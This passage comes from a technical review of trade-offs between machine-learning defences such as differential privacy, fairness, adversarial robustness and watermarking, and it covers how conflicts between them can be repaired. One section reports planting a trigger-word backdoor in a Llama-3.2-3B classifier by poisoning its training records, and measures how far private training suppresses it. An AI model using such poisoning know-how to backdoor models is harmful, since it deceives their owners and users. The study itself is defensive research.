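Privacy and fairness interfere with each other partly because some of the same factors affect both. Records from small groups tend to have larger gradients and to lie closer to the decision boundary. Clipping gradients for privacy therefore removes more of what the model would learn from these records, and the resulting accuracy gap between groups widens as the privacy budget gets stricter. In theory, exact group fairness and differential privacy are incompatible.

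### Fairness and the decision boundary

Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, worked out why fairness can bring the boundary closer to the data. Their simplest case has two groups of equal size and a single measurement for each person. In the first group, the measurement follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_-$ and standard deviation 1. The second group has a higher mean, $\mu_+$, and a larger standard deviation, $K$. The classifier uses a threshold to predict which group a person belongs to, so the groups are also the labels. Fairness means equal error rates, which requires the threshold

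$$\theta_f=\mu_-+\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{K+1}$$

Suppose the means are −1 and 1 and $K=5$. The most accurate threshold is 0.79, which misclassifies 4% of the first group and 48% of the second. The fair threshold is −0.67, which misclassifies 37% of each. It is much closer to the centre of the first group, where people are most concentrated, so the share of people whom the classifier gets right but would get wrong after a shift of 0.1 rises from 0.8% to 2.3%. The threshold that best resists such shifts is 0.89, so robustness requires moving the threshold in the opposite direction from fairness.

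This result occurs because the threshold is the median of the data. If two groups of equal size have equal error rates, half of all the data must lie on each side of the threshold. No other point has a smaller average distance to the data than the median.

The proof covers only this simple kind of classifier and a limited range of $K$, but Tran and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks trained on UTKFace, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. They used the gap between the model's two highest class probabilities as a stand-in for distance. Stronger fairness penalties reduced this gap, and perturbations caused up to 9% more errors than without a penalty. Only the face images had demographic groups. For the other two datasets, they treated the object classes as groups, so those results are weaker evidence about fairness between people.

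Capping each example's loss at 1 reduced the problem. Without a cap, badly misclassified examples can have very large losses, and the fairness penalty then moves the decision boundary a long way to balance the groups' average losses.

### Attempts to repair the conflicts

One of the two repairs Szyller and Asokan tried was to weaken one of the defences, which mostly failed. Raising the privacy budget improved the backdoor watermark, but its accuracy stayed below 0.5 at all three budgets they tried. With adversarial training, marking 20% or 35% of the images instead of 10% didn't make radioactive data effective again, and it lowered clean accuracy. Cutting the backdoor watermark from 100 images to 25 helped robust accuracy, but the conflicts on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 remained and the watermark became weaker evidence. The only weaker setting that removed a conflict was the smaller perturbation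 budget on Fashion-MNIST, described earlier. They also doubt that larger models would help, because their models already fitted the training data well.

The second repair was to exempt the marked images from the training defence. With DP-SGD, this restored the backdoor watermark on Fashion-MNIST and on MNIST, where watermark accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.97. On CIFAR-10, it rose only from 0.12 to 0.67, which still counted as a conflict. With adversarial training, the exemption helped little. The loss difference for radioactive data stayed at 0.004 or less, and the conflicts with the backdoor watermark remained.

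The causes of the conflicts may explain these results. DP-SGD prevents the model from memorising the watermark, and the exemption removes that obstacle. Adversarial training on the other images still teaches the model to ignore small perturbations, which weakens the radioactive marks.

The exemption leaves the formal privacy guarantee in doubt, but Szyller and Asokan point out that public pre-training followed by private fine-tuning also mixes ordinary and private training. If the watermark images are separate from the private records, an ordinary update on the images uses no new information from those records. The guarantee should then still hold for the private records, though not for the watermark images.

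### Watermarks with larger perturbations

The cause of the conflict between adversarial training and a backdoor watermark is less certain. Duddu and colleagues say adversarial training suppresses the watermark, but in Szyller and Asokan's experiments the watermark survived and robust accuracy fell. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the randomly labelled watermark images make it easier for an attack to find a perturbation that changes the prediction. If so, changing the watermark images should help more than changing how the model trains on them.

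In *Elevating Defenses*, Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2023) replaced the unrelated watermark images with adversarial examples made from the training data, which resemble what the model sees in adversarial training. To keep the two sets distinct, they used larger perturbations for the watermark than for adversarial training (0.4 against 0.25 on MNIST, and 0.3 against 0.15 on Fashion-MNIST). An adversarially trained model resists perturbations only up to a size slightly larger than those it trained on. On MNIST, its robust accuracy fell from 92.82% at 0.25 to 46.28% at 0.3 and 0.1% at 0.4. A large enough gap therefore lets the owner tell the watermark from ordinary robustness.

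The table gives percentages for MNIST first and Fashion-MNIST second. The last column shows how much of the watermark carried over to a copy that a thief trained on the model's outputs without knowing how the owner had trained the original model.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Watermark accuracy | Watermark accuracy in copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 99.2 / 86.91 | 92.82 / 70.95 | – | – |
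| With unrelated watermark images | 99.02 / 85.42 | 88.39 / 57.75 | 100 / 100 | 6 / 8 |
| With adversarial watermark images | 99.03 / 86.49 | 92.01 / 65.84 | 100 / 93 | 54 / 56 |

The unrelated images reduce robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 13 points, which is a conflict under Szyller and Asokan's 10-point limit. The adversarial images reduce it by 5 points, which is within the limit. They also carry over to the copy far better, although their rates of 54% and 56% are only just above the 50% that Thakkar and colleagues require as proof of ownership.

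The adversarial watermark has weaknesses too. When a thief steals the Fashion-MNIST model itself and prunes 90% of its parameters, watermark accuracy drops to almost 30%, lower than for a watermark made of unrelated images. A competitor's independently trained model might also recognise the watermark images if it was trained with larger perturbations, which could lead to a false accusation. Both datasets are easy, and the results don't include the variation between runs. Still, they show that whether the two kinds of defence conflict in this way depends on the choice of watermark.

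### When defences help each other

Duddu and colleagues describe three ways two defences can align: neither affects the risk the other addresses, one reduces that risk, or one automatically provides the other's protection. For example, fairness can automatically provide attribute privacy, because an attacker should learn little about a sensitive attribute such as race from predictions that are independent of it. However, *SoK* cites Ferry and colleagues, who inferred sensitive attributes from fair models when the attacker knew the fairness algorithm and its settings.

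Differential privacy can reduce the risk of poisoning because it limits the influence of each training record. To test this, Waheed and colleagues planted a backdoor in their Llama-3.2-3B film-review classifier by adding a trigger word to some of its 67,349 training records. The table shows how often the trigger worked.

| Poisoned records | Attack success without DP-SGD (%) | With DP-SGD, ε = 8 (%) | With DP-SGD, ε = 1 (%) |
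|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.43 | 2.43 | 1.26 |
| 67 | 98.93 | 3.60 | 1.96 |
| 673 | 99.95 | 54.67 | 50.19 |
| 3,367 | 100.00 | 97.29 | 98.55 |

DP-SGD almost eliminated the backdoor with 67 poisoned records but gave practically no protection with 3,367. Waheed and colleagues attribute this to the way the privacy guarantee weakens for groups. Leaving the small allowance $\delta$ aside, if two datasets differ in $k$ records, the guarantee becomes

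$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

This explains why protection declines as the number of poisoned records grows, but the bound is too loose to explain why the defence worked against 67 records. At $\varepsilon=1$, it allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of $e^{67}$, or about $10^{29}$. The protection must come from the practical effect of clipping and noise on a small set of unusual records, and an attacker might find poisoned records that are less affected by them.

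Earlier studies, on simpler or smaller models, disagree about whether private training protects against poisoning. Waheed and colleagues cite Jagielski and Oprea (2021), who found that private models can be more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary ones. Waheed and colleagues also cite Hong and colleagues (2020), who attribute the protection to clipping alone and found it only at privacy budgets too loose to give a useful guarantee.

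DP-SGD weakens an owner's watermark in the same way. The 67 poisoned reviews and the 100 watermark images are both small sets of outliers that a model has to memorise, and DP-SGD suppresses both. Radioactive data, which marks a tenth of the images, survives DP-SGD for much the same reason as a large poisoning attack does.

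## Adding a penalty for each defence to the training loss

When two defences conflict, an engineer can sometimes change the training so that the model learns both at once. The simplest way is to minimise the ordinary task loss plus a penalty for each defence:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|D_{tr}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{tr}}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\;+\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i P_i(\theta)$$

The penalty $P_i$ grows as protection against risk $i$ gets worse. For fairness, it could be the difference between two groups' average losses. The weight $\lambda_i$ sets how large an increase in task loss a given reduction in the penalty can offset. Suppose a change to the parameters would lower a penalty by 0.10 and raise the task loss by 0.15. With a weight of 2, the change lowers the total loss by 0.05, so gradient descent tends to make it. With a weight of 1, the change raises the total loss by 0.05.

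The engineer finds the penalty weights by experiment, because no formula gives the right ones in advance. This means training a model for each candidate set of weights, measuring its clean accuracy and protection on data kept out of training, and choosing the set with the best balance. Protection has to be measured directly because the penalties only approximate the protection metrics. For example, two groups can have the same average loss but different error rates.

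No penalty on the parameters can provide differential privacy, because it is a property of the training procedure. Researchers instead keep the clipping and noise of DP-SGD and change the gradients to which these are applied. Duddu and colleagues class both this approach and the use of penalties as optimisation.

### Why private and adversarial training interfere

Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022), in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, explain the interference using logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on data that a flat boundary can separate perfectly. For labels $y=\pm1$ and perturbations of length up to $c$, the worst-case loss is

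$$\ell_a(\theta)=\log\left(1+e^{-y x^\top\theta+c\|\theta\|}\right)$$

At the best parameters $\theta^*$, the greatest curvature of this loss is $c/(2\|\theta^*\|)$. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the parameters change, and models at sharp minima tend to do worse on new data. A larger perturbation budget raises $c$, and clipping lowers $\|\theta^*\|$ by limiting the size of the parameters. Halving the length of the parameters therefore sharpens the minimum as much as doubling the perturbation budget.

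Hayes and colleagues checked this on MNIST with 2,500 small models trained with clipping but no noise, and another 2,500 trained with full differential privacy. In both sets, models with higher curvature tended to have lower test accuracy.

Noise should also make private robust training harder on larger images, because their bound on the training loss includes a term $d\sigma^2$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Consistent with this, privacy reduced the benefit of adversarial training for their neural networks more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. On MNIST, clean accuracy was 99.03% with no defence, 99.20% with adversarial training, 96.10% with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=3.8$ and 94.43% with both.

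Adversarial training can also weaken privacy. Hayes and colleagues cite Song and colleagues (2019), who tested six defences against adversarial examples and found that all six made membership inference easier. If DP-SGD clips $K$ perturbed copies of a record separately, each to norm $C$, that record can shift the summed gradient by up to $KC$ instead of $C$, so the same privacy guarantee needs $K$ times as much noise.

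### Using one adversarial example per record

Bu, Li and Zhao avoid this multiplication with DP-Adv. At each step, the training program attacks the current model to find one perturbed version of each example in the batch. It computes each example's gradient on the perturbed version alone, then clips the gradients and adds noise as usual.

*Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) tests the method with small convolutional networks. All figures except $\varepsilon$ are percentages.

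| Dataset | ε | DP-SGD, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust | Both, clean | Both, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 94.67 | 99.11 | 94.59 | 94.70 | 73.15 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 81.85 | 85.72 | 76.71 | 72.50 | 46.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 54.62 | 65.97 | 33.69 | 43.08 | 24.37 |

The combination exceeds at least one of Szyller and Asokan's 10-point limits on every dataset. Robust accuracy falls by 21 points on MNIST and 30 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it falls by only 9, but clean accuracy is almost 12 points lower than with DP-SGD alone.

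Thakkar and colleagues question the formal privacy guarantee because the training examples come from a non-private attack and change in every pass through the data. They ran a membership inference attack on the CIFAR-10 model, which did little better than guessing. This is weak evidence of privacy, since a stronger attack might succeed.

A better reason to trust the guarantee is that each perturbation depends only on one record and on the current parameters, which are already private. Clipping still limits that record's effect on the step to $C$, so the usual accounting applies. *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument for its own method, which allows several copies of each record.

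### Averaging over noisy copies before clipping

Wu and colleagues' method, DP-CERT, adds random noise to each image to make $K$ copies and averages their gradients with that of the original. DP-SGD then clips the average:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\alpha}{|B|}\left[\sum_{i\in B}\text{clip}_C\!\left(\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{j=0}^{K}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i^j),y_i)\right)+\rho C\,\xi\right]$$

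Here $B$ is the batch, $x_i^0$ the original image, $\rho$ the noise multiplier and $\xi$ standard Gaussian noise. Each record contributes at most $C$ in total, however many copies the program makes, so the copies use no extra privacy budget, though they do take more time and memory.

One version adds a true penalty, $\gamma D_{KL}(F_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,F_\theta(x_i^j))$, for each random copy $x_i^j$ of the input $x_i$. $F_\theta$ is the model's list of class probabilities, $D_{KL}$ measures how far two such lists differ, and $\gamma$ is the weight. The penalty discourages the model from changing its prediction when noise changes the input. Another version replaces the random copies with adversarial ones.

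After training, Wu and colleagues apply randomised smoothing and measure certified accuracy. This is the share of test images that are classified correctly and whose prediction no perturbation of length up to 0.25 can change. The guarantee has a small probability of error. Each table cell gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in percent. All the private models have $\varepsilon=3$.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
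|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.14 / 83.6 | 89.28 / 55.5 | 94.79 / 9.5 |
| DP-SGD | 98.13 / 88.3 | 85.87 / 53.2 | 89.74 / 3.3 |
| DP-SGD, noisy copies | 98.13 / 95.7 | 84.76 / 75.8 | 87.61 / 41.8 |
| DP-SGD, noisy copies and penalty | 97.86 / 95.9 | 84.19 / 75.7 | 88.53 / 41.6 |
| DP-SGD, adversarial copies | 98.08 / 96.0 | 83.97 / 75.9 | 87.89 / 44.3 |

The noisy copies account for nearly all the improvement. On CIFAR-10, they raise certified accuracy from 3.3% to 41.8% and lower clean accuracy by about two points. The penalty recovers almost one of those points but adds no protection. Adding more copies hardly helped on Fashion-MNIST, and Wu and colleagues recommend using as few as possible.

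The comparison is limited because Wu and colleagues measured clean accuracy without smoothing, although the certificate applies only to the smoothed model. They also didn't include a non-private model trained on noisy copies, so the results don't show how much adding privacy reduces robustness. The CIFAR-10 network was pretrained on public ImageNet images, which helps to explain its high clean accuracy.

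### Retuning the clipping norm and learning rate

An engineer may be able to make a private model more robust without adding another defence, by tuning the clipping norm and the learning rate (the step size), neither of which affects $\varepsilon$. Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, searched for the values that gave the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained a linear classifier on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The private models in the table have $\varepsilon=2$, and the last three columns give robust accuracy at three perturbation sizes. The adversarially trained models were trained on perturbations of up to 2/255.

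| Training | Clean (%) | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, tuned for clean accuracy | 92.87 | 33.21 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Private, tuned for robustness | 89.69 | 81.05 | 68.85 | 39.63 |
| Private and adversarial | 90.46 | 83.83 | 75.56 | 53.61 |
| Non-private, tuned for clean accuracy | 94.55 | 59.56 | 15.99 | 0.00 |
| Non-private, tuned for robustness | 94.29 | 79.79 | 53.56 | 8.14 |
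| Non-private and adversarial | 93.42 | 89.07 | 83.07 | 66.99 |

Retuning raised the private model's robust accuracy at 4/255 from almost zero to 68.85% and lowered its clean accuracy by about three points. Adding adversarial training raised robust accuracy by another seven points. At the 2/255 used in training, the combined model's robust accuracy is about five points lower than with adversarial training alone, and its clean accuracy is two or three points lower than that of the private model tuned for accuracy. Both losses are within Szyller and Asokan's limits.

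Bu and Zhang explain the effect with two classes of points, one more scattered than the other. In ordinary training, the scattered class has larger gradients, which pull the boundary to the most accurate position. A very small clipping norm gives every example an equal pull, so the boundary can settle further from the compact class, where it is more robust to perturbations. In this simple case, the model gains robustness but misclassifies more of the scattered class. Clipping moves the boundary in the same direction as robustness does in Tran and colleagues' two-group example, and fairness would move it back.

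The learning rate may explain why small clipping norms look harmful in Hayes and colleagues' analysis but helpful in Bu and Zhang's. When DP-SGD clips nearly every gradient, the size of a step depends on the clipping norm multiplied by the learning rate, so a higher learning rate can let the parameters grow even when the clipping norm is small.

The good results also depend on pre-training. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, Bu and Zhang trained every layer of a pre-trained network to recognise smiles. Robust accuracy at 2/255 was 1.26% with $\varepsilon=2$ and 1.19% without privacy, though they had not searched for robust settings on this dataset. In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) used DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=3$ and reached 58% clean accuracy but only 3% robust accuracy at 4/255. In their theory, the weakness comes partly from the noise,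 which makes the network learn patterns unrelated to the classes.

Xu and Chen also tested pre-training on public data that differs from the private data. They pre-trained a network on upright CIFAR-10 images and privately fine-tuned it on rotated ones. Accuracy fell from 91% with no rotation to 43% at 45 degrees. An owner whose private images differ greatly from any public dataset should therefore expect less from pre-training than Bu and Zhang's results suggest.

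Other kinds of privacy can conflict with robustness more directly. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model to reconstruct what its training data looked like. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) finds that recent defences against inversion work because the model relies on non-robust features, which are patterns that help it classify ordinary inputs but that a tiny perturbation can change. Adversarial training removes those features, so it can weaken the protection against inversion. The paper's algorithm, AT-AT, lets an engineer trade inversion protection for robustness, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

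### Making robustness more even across classes

Adversarial training often leaves some classes easier to attack than others, even when all have the same number of training images. Most research on both robustness and fairness tries to reduce this gap between object classes, such as cats and lorries, rather than gaps between groups of people.

The common approach gives each class $y$ its own weight $w_y$ and perturbation limit $\epsilon_y$:

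$$\min_\theta\sum_y \frac{w_y}{|D_y|}\sum_{x\in D_y}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_y}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)$$

$D_y$ is the set of training images in class $y$. A higher weight makes errors on a class count for more. A larger limit pushes the decision boundary away from the class, which often makes the model worse on a similar class. A larger limit can also make a difficult class too hard to learn.

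Wei and colleagues (2023) adjust these limits during training in a method called CFA. As *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) describes it, CFA sets each class's perturbation limit and strength of regularisation according to the model's robust accuracy on that class in validation data. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) tested CFA on CIFAR-100:

| Measure | Average over classes (%) | Worst class (%) |
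|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 55.57 | 23.00 |
| Robust accuracy | 24.56 | 2.00 |

The model still has almost no protection on its weakest class. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so 2% is two images, and differences of a point or two between methods mean little. To reduce this noise, *DAFA* (2024) averages the results of 15 models, from the last five training epochs of three runs. It finds that class-specific weights and class-specific limits each improve results on the worst class.

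Ma and colleagues instead penalise the variance of the classes' error rates under attack, according to the survey of earlier work in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025). Variance alone is a poor target because a heavy penalty on it could favour making the better class worse. For example, if two classes have error rates of 40% and 60%, raising the first to 60% removes the variance. Targeting worst-class accuracy avoids this problem, because harming the better class doesn't improve that accuracy.

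*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* criticises most earlier methods because they set class weights by rules of thumb. Its method optimises the weights together with the model's parameters. Owners can also check a finished model with *GF-Score* (2026), which measures differences in robustness between classes without retraining or running attacks.

### Clipping that treats groups unequally

Private training tends to reduce accuracy more for small groups, partly because clipping can change the direction of each step. Suppose three examples from a large group each have the gradient (1, 0), and one example from a small group has the gradient (0, 6). Their sum is (3, 6), which points mostly in the small group's direction. Clipping each gradient to a norm of 1 shortens the small group's gradient to (0, 1), so the sum becomes (3, 1), which points mostly in the large group's direction.

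Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, argue that this change of direction is the main cause of the unfairness. Clipping also makes the summed gradient shorter, but a higher learning rate can correct for that. To separate the two effects, they trained models on MNIST with few examples of the digit 8. They added no noise, so these models have no privacy guarantee.

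| Error from clipping | Accuracy on digit 2 (%) | Accuracy on digit 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 99.0 | 93.5 |
| Direction only | 96.8 | 84.1 |

Their measure of fairness compares what privacy costs each group $k$:

$$\pi_k=\text{acc}(\theta^*;D_k)-\mathbb{E}\left[\text{acc}(\tilde\theta;D_k)\right]$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the parameters without privacy, $\tilde\theta$ are the private ones, and the expectation averages over the randomness of private training. The measure excludes any unfairness already present without privacy. If privacy lowers one group's accuracy from 95% to 90% and another's from 80% to 75%, both fall by five points and the difference between the drops is zero.

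Shrinking all gradients by the same factor corrects this. In the example above, dividing by six gives a sum of (0.5, 1), which points in the original direction. Esipova and colleagues adapt an existing algorithm that does this, and report that it reduces both the accuracy each group loses to privacy and the gap between groups. Their method needs no group labels, unlike the earlier DP-SGD-Fair, which sets a separate clipping norm for each group. The drawback is a weaker signal, because the rescaled sum in the example is about a third as long as the clipped one while the noise stays the same.

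Two later methods adapt the clipping threshold during training. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) sets a minimum value, because a threshold that falls too low would again shorten large gradients the most. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) combines the adaptive threshold with a smooth function that replaces the abrupt cut-off. This combination reduced the differences in loss between demographic groups on three datasets, but smoothing without the adaptive threshold did not.

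Better clipping may still leave part of the gap. Esipova and colleagues expect errors from noise to cancel out over training because noise has no consistent direction. Xu and Chen's analysis gives noise a larger role. For each group, their upper bound on the test loss includes a term proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma_n}{\Lambda\,\gamma\,\|u\|}$$

where $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\gamma$ the group's share of the data and $\|u\|$ the strength of the features that identify its class. The factor $\Lambda$ is smaller for groups whose gradients need more clipping. Halving a group's share doubles this term, even if clipping treats every group alike. In Xu and Chen's tests on artificial data, the differences in loss between groups grew as they added noise.

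### Penalties for unstable explanations

An attacker can sometimes change a model's explanation of a prediction without changing the prediction itself. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) discourages this with a penalty:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\max_{x'}\,s\!\left(\text{IG}(x,x')\right)\right]$$

The perturbed input $x'$ must stay close to $x$. Integrated gradients ($\text{IG}$) divide the change in loss between $x$ and $x'$ among the input's features, and $s$ measures the size of the resulting vector of attributions.

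If $s$ adds up the features' contributions, the sum equals $\ell(x')-\ell(x)$. With $\lambda=1$, the objective becomes the largest loss at any nearby $x'$, which is the objective of ordinary adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore stabilises explanations only weakly, because contributions of opposite sign, such as +5 and −5, cancel in the sum. Adding up their absolute values avoids this.

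*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes a less direct approach that had small effects in some tests. In one test, the sensitivity of an image model's explanations was 0.14 without regularisation, and 0.13 and 0.12 in two regularised versions. Each figure had a spread of at least 0.06.

### A good model that no weighting selects

Even with unlimited tuning, a weighted sum can miss a model the owner would want. Suppose training can produce three models, and the owner scores each as $w$ times its clean accuracy plus $1-w$ times its robust accuracy.

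| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 2/3 | Score, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65.0 | 73.3 | 80.0 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.0 |
| C | 84 | 49 | 66.5 | 72.3 | 77.0 |

C is on the Pareto frontier, since A is less robust and B is less accurate on clean inputs. But C scores higher than A only when the weight $w$ is below 0.6, and higher than B only when $w$ is above 0.73, so no weight gives C the highest score of the three.

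On a graph of the two accuracies, C lies below the straight line between A and B. At a clean accuracy of 84, robust accuracy is 52 on the line and 49 for C. An owner could reach that point on the line by sending 40% of inputs to A and 60% to B at random, but the same X-ray might then get different answers on different days. If the owner needs a single model with a clean accuracy of at least 84, C is the best choice, and a constraint on clean accuracy would select it.

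In practice, training minimises losses instead of maximising accuracies and rarely finds the exact minimum. It could therefore still produce a model like C by chance, but trying more penalty weights is not a reliable way to find one.

### The cost of tuning

Each extra penalty multiplies the number of combinations of weights to try. With five candidate values per weight, one penalty requires training five models, two require 25 and five require 3,125. Repeating each run five times to allow for random variation raises the last figure to 15,625. Hayes and colleagues could train 5,000 models because each was only a logistic regression on MNIST.

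Researchers can reduce the search by removing a setting. Bu and Zhang found that they could fix the clipping norm near zero and tune only the learning rate. With eight candidate values for each setting, this cuts the search from 64 runs to eight. Class-specific methods can't use a full grid, because a weight and a limit for each class of CIFAR-100 make 200 settings. They need rules or algorithms to set the values during training.

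Tuning on private data also weakens the privacy guarantee. The $\varepsilon$ that researchers report usually covers a single training run, but the choice between runs can also reveal something about the data. Under the simplest accounting rule, the $\varepsilon$ values of the runs add up, so choosing the best of eight models trained at $\varepsilon=2$ gives a total of 16. More careful accounting lowers that total, and tuning on public data avoids the extra privacy loss.

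## Setting each defence as a constraint on training

With penalties, an engineer chooses the weights and finds out after training how much protection they give. With constraints, the engineer (or a regulator) states the required protection, and the training procedure looks for the weights. If $r_i(\theta)$ measures risk $i$, such as the gap in error rates between two groups, and $c_i$ is the largest acceptable value, the problem is

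$$\min_\theta \; \bar\ell(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad r_i(\theta)\le c_i \;\text{ for } i=1,\dots,k$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average task loss. Gradient descent has no direct way to respect a limit, so researchers usually combine the loss and the limits in one function, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\theta,\lambda)=\bar\ell(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\left(r_i(\theta)-c_i\right),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

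Suppose an opponent could choose the multipliers $\lambda_i$ to make $L$ as large as possible. If the model breaks a limit, the term in brackets is positive, so the opponent can raise $L$ without bound by increasing that limit's multiplier. If the model stays within every limit, the opponent can do no better than set the multipliers to zero, which leaves only the task loss. Minimising the opponent's best result, $\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge0}L(\theta,\lambda)$, is therefore the same as solving the original problem.

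In practice, the training program alternates between two updates:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\lambda),\qquad \lambda_i\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;\lambda_i+s\,(r_i(\theta)-c_i)\right)$$

The model trains with the current multipliers as penalty weights. Each multiplier then rises if the model breaks the corresponding limit, or falls, but never below zero, if the model is within it. This is called primal-dual training because $\theta$ and $\lambda$ are known as the primal and dual variables.

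For example, suppose the fairness gap is 0.12, the limit is 0.05, the step size $s$ is 10 and the multiplier starts at 0. The gap exceeds the limit by 0.07, so the multiplier rises to 0.7. If more training narrows the gap to 0.08, the multiplier rises by another 0.3 to 1.0. If the gap then falls to 0.03, the multiplier drops to 0.8, which increases the relative weight of the task loss.

The multiplier update needs only the measured risk, not its gradient, so a limit can apply to an error rate itself even if the model trains on a smooth substitute. Each limit adds only one multiplier, so one training run can include several limits without a grid search over penalty weights. The engineer still has to choose the limits and the step sizes.

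### Why training can miss the best model

In the earlier example, model A had 90% clean and 40% robust accuracy, B had 80% and 60%, and C had 84% and 49%. Requiring at least 83% clean accuracy rules out B. C is more robust than A, so C is the solution, even though no weighting of the two accuracies would select it.

Alternating updates may still miss C, because at any moment they optimise a weighted sum, here robust accuracy plus $\lambda$ times clean accuracy's margin over 83%. B has the highest total when $\lambda$ is below 2, and A has the highest when it is above 2. B breaks the limit, so $\lambda$ rises until training switches to A. A is seven points inside the limit, so $\lambda$ then falls until training switches back. Over time, training spends about 30% of its rounds on A and 70% on B. Sending inputs to the two models at random in those proportions averages 83% clean and 54% robust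 accuracy. This is more robust than C, but the answers are inconsistent.

The difference between 54 and 49 is a duality gap. A convex problem, where the loss and the risks are bowl-shaped functions of the parameters, has no such gap if some model keeps every risk strictly below its limit. Neural network training isn't convex, so it can have a gap. Gradient descent may also find a poor model for the current multipliers, and averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't usually give a network that behaves like a mixture of both.

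Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, show that the gap can be small if the network is flexible enough. They assume that for any mixture of two models, some single model gives nearly the same outputs. The remaining error then depends on how close those outputs are and on the amount of training data. Their result covers the objective and the limit separately on new data, whereas standard theory for a fixed penalty covers only the weighted total. But they also assume that training finds an exact minimum of the Lagrangian, and they show only that at least one such minimum nearly meets the limit, so training a real network may not reach that minimum.

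### A limit on the loss from clean inputs

Robey and colleagues apply the method to adversarial training. They minimise the loss on perturbed inputs while keeping the loss on clean inputs at or below $\rho$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\right]\le\rho$$

The set $\Delta$ contains the allowed perturbations. "Semi-infinite" in the title refers to another way of writing the inner maximum. For each example, training minimises a number $t(x,y)$ that must be at least as large as the loss under every allowed perturbation, which gives infinitely many constraints. The multipliers on these constraints form a probability distribution over perturbations that favours those with a high loss. Training can therefore sample damaging perturbations instead of searching for the single worst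 one. In practice, it adds random noise to each step of an ordinary gradient attack.

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 and a 20-step gradient attack. TRADES is a method that uses a fixed penalty. The fixed-weight rows use Robey and colleagues' method with the multiplier held constant.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
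| Ordinary | 94.0 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial training | 83.8 | 48.1 |
| TRADES | 80.7 | 49.6 |
| Limit ρ = 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 |
| Limit ρ = 0.8 | 85.0 | 50.1 |
| Limit ρ = 1.0 | 82.1 | 51.7 |
| Fixed weight 0.1 | 86.4 | 49.5 |
| Fixed weight 0.5 | 86.5 | 46.8 |
| Fixed weight 1.0 | 84.5 | 45.8 |

With $\rho=0.8$, the model is more accurate on both clean and perturbed images than a model trained with ordinary adversarial training. As intended, the multiplier rose early in training, when the clean loss was above the limit, and fell after several epochs, once the model met the limit.

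Robey and colleagues credit the strong robustness to this updating, but their figures only partly support that. No fixed weight reached 50% robust accuracy. However, a fixed weight of 0.1 beat the limit of 0.5 on both measures, and they tried no smaller weight, even though robust accuracy was highest at 0.1 among the fixed weights. Much of the improvement over adversarial training remains with a fixed weight, so that part may come from the noisy attack or from including clean images in the loss. The attack is also weaker than AutoAttack, so testing with AutoAttack might lower all the robust accuracy figures.

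The limit applies to the loss, not accuracy, so an owner who wants 83% clean accuracy can't tell in advance which $\rho$ will give it. Here 0.8 is strict enough and 1.0 is not, but the owner would learn this only by training both models.

### Limits on the gap between classes

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses constraints to make adversarial training protect object classes more evenly. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised a model's error rate on clean images from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats, but only from 3.5% to 6.4% for ships. Under attack, the model misclassified 82.7% of cat images and 34.3% of car images.

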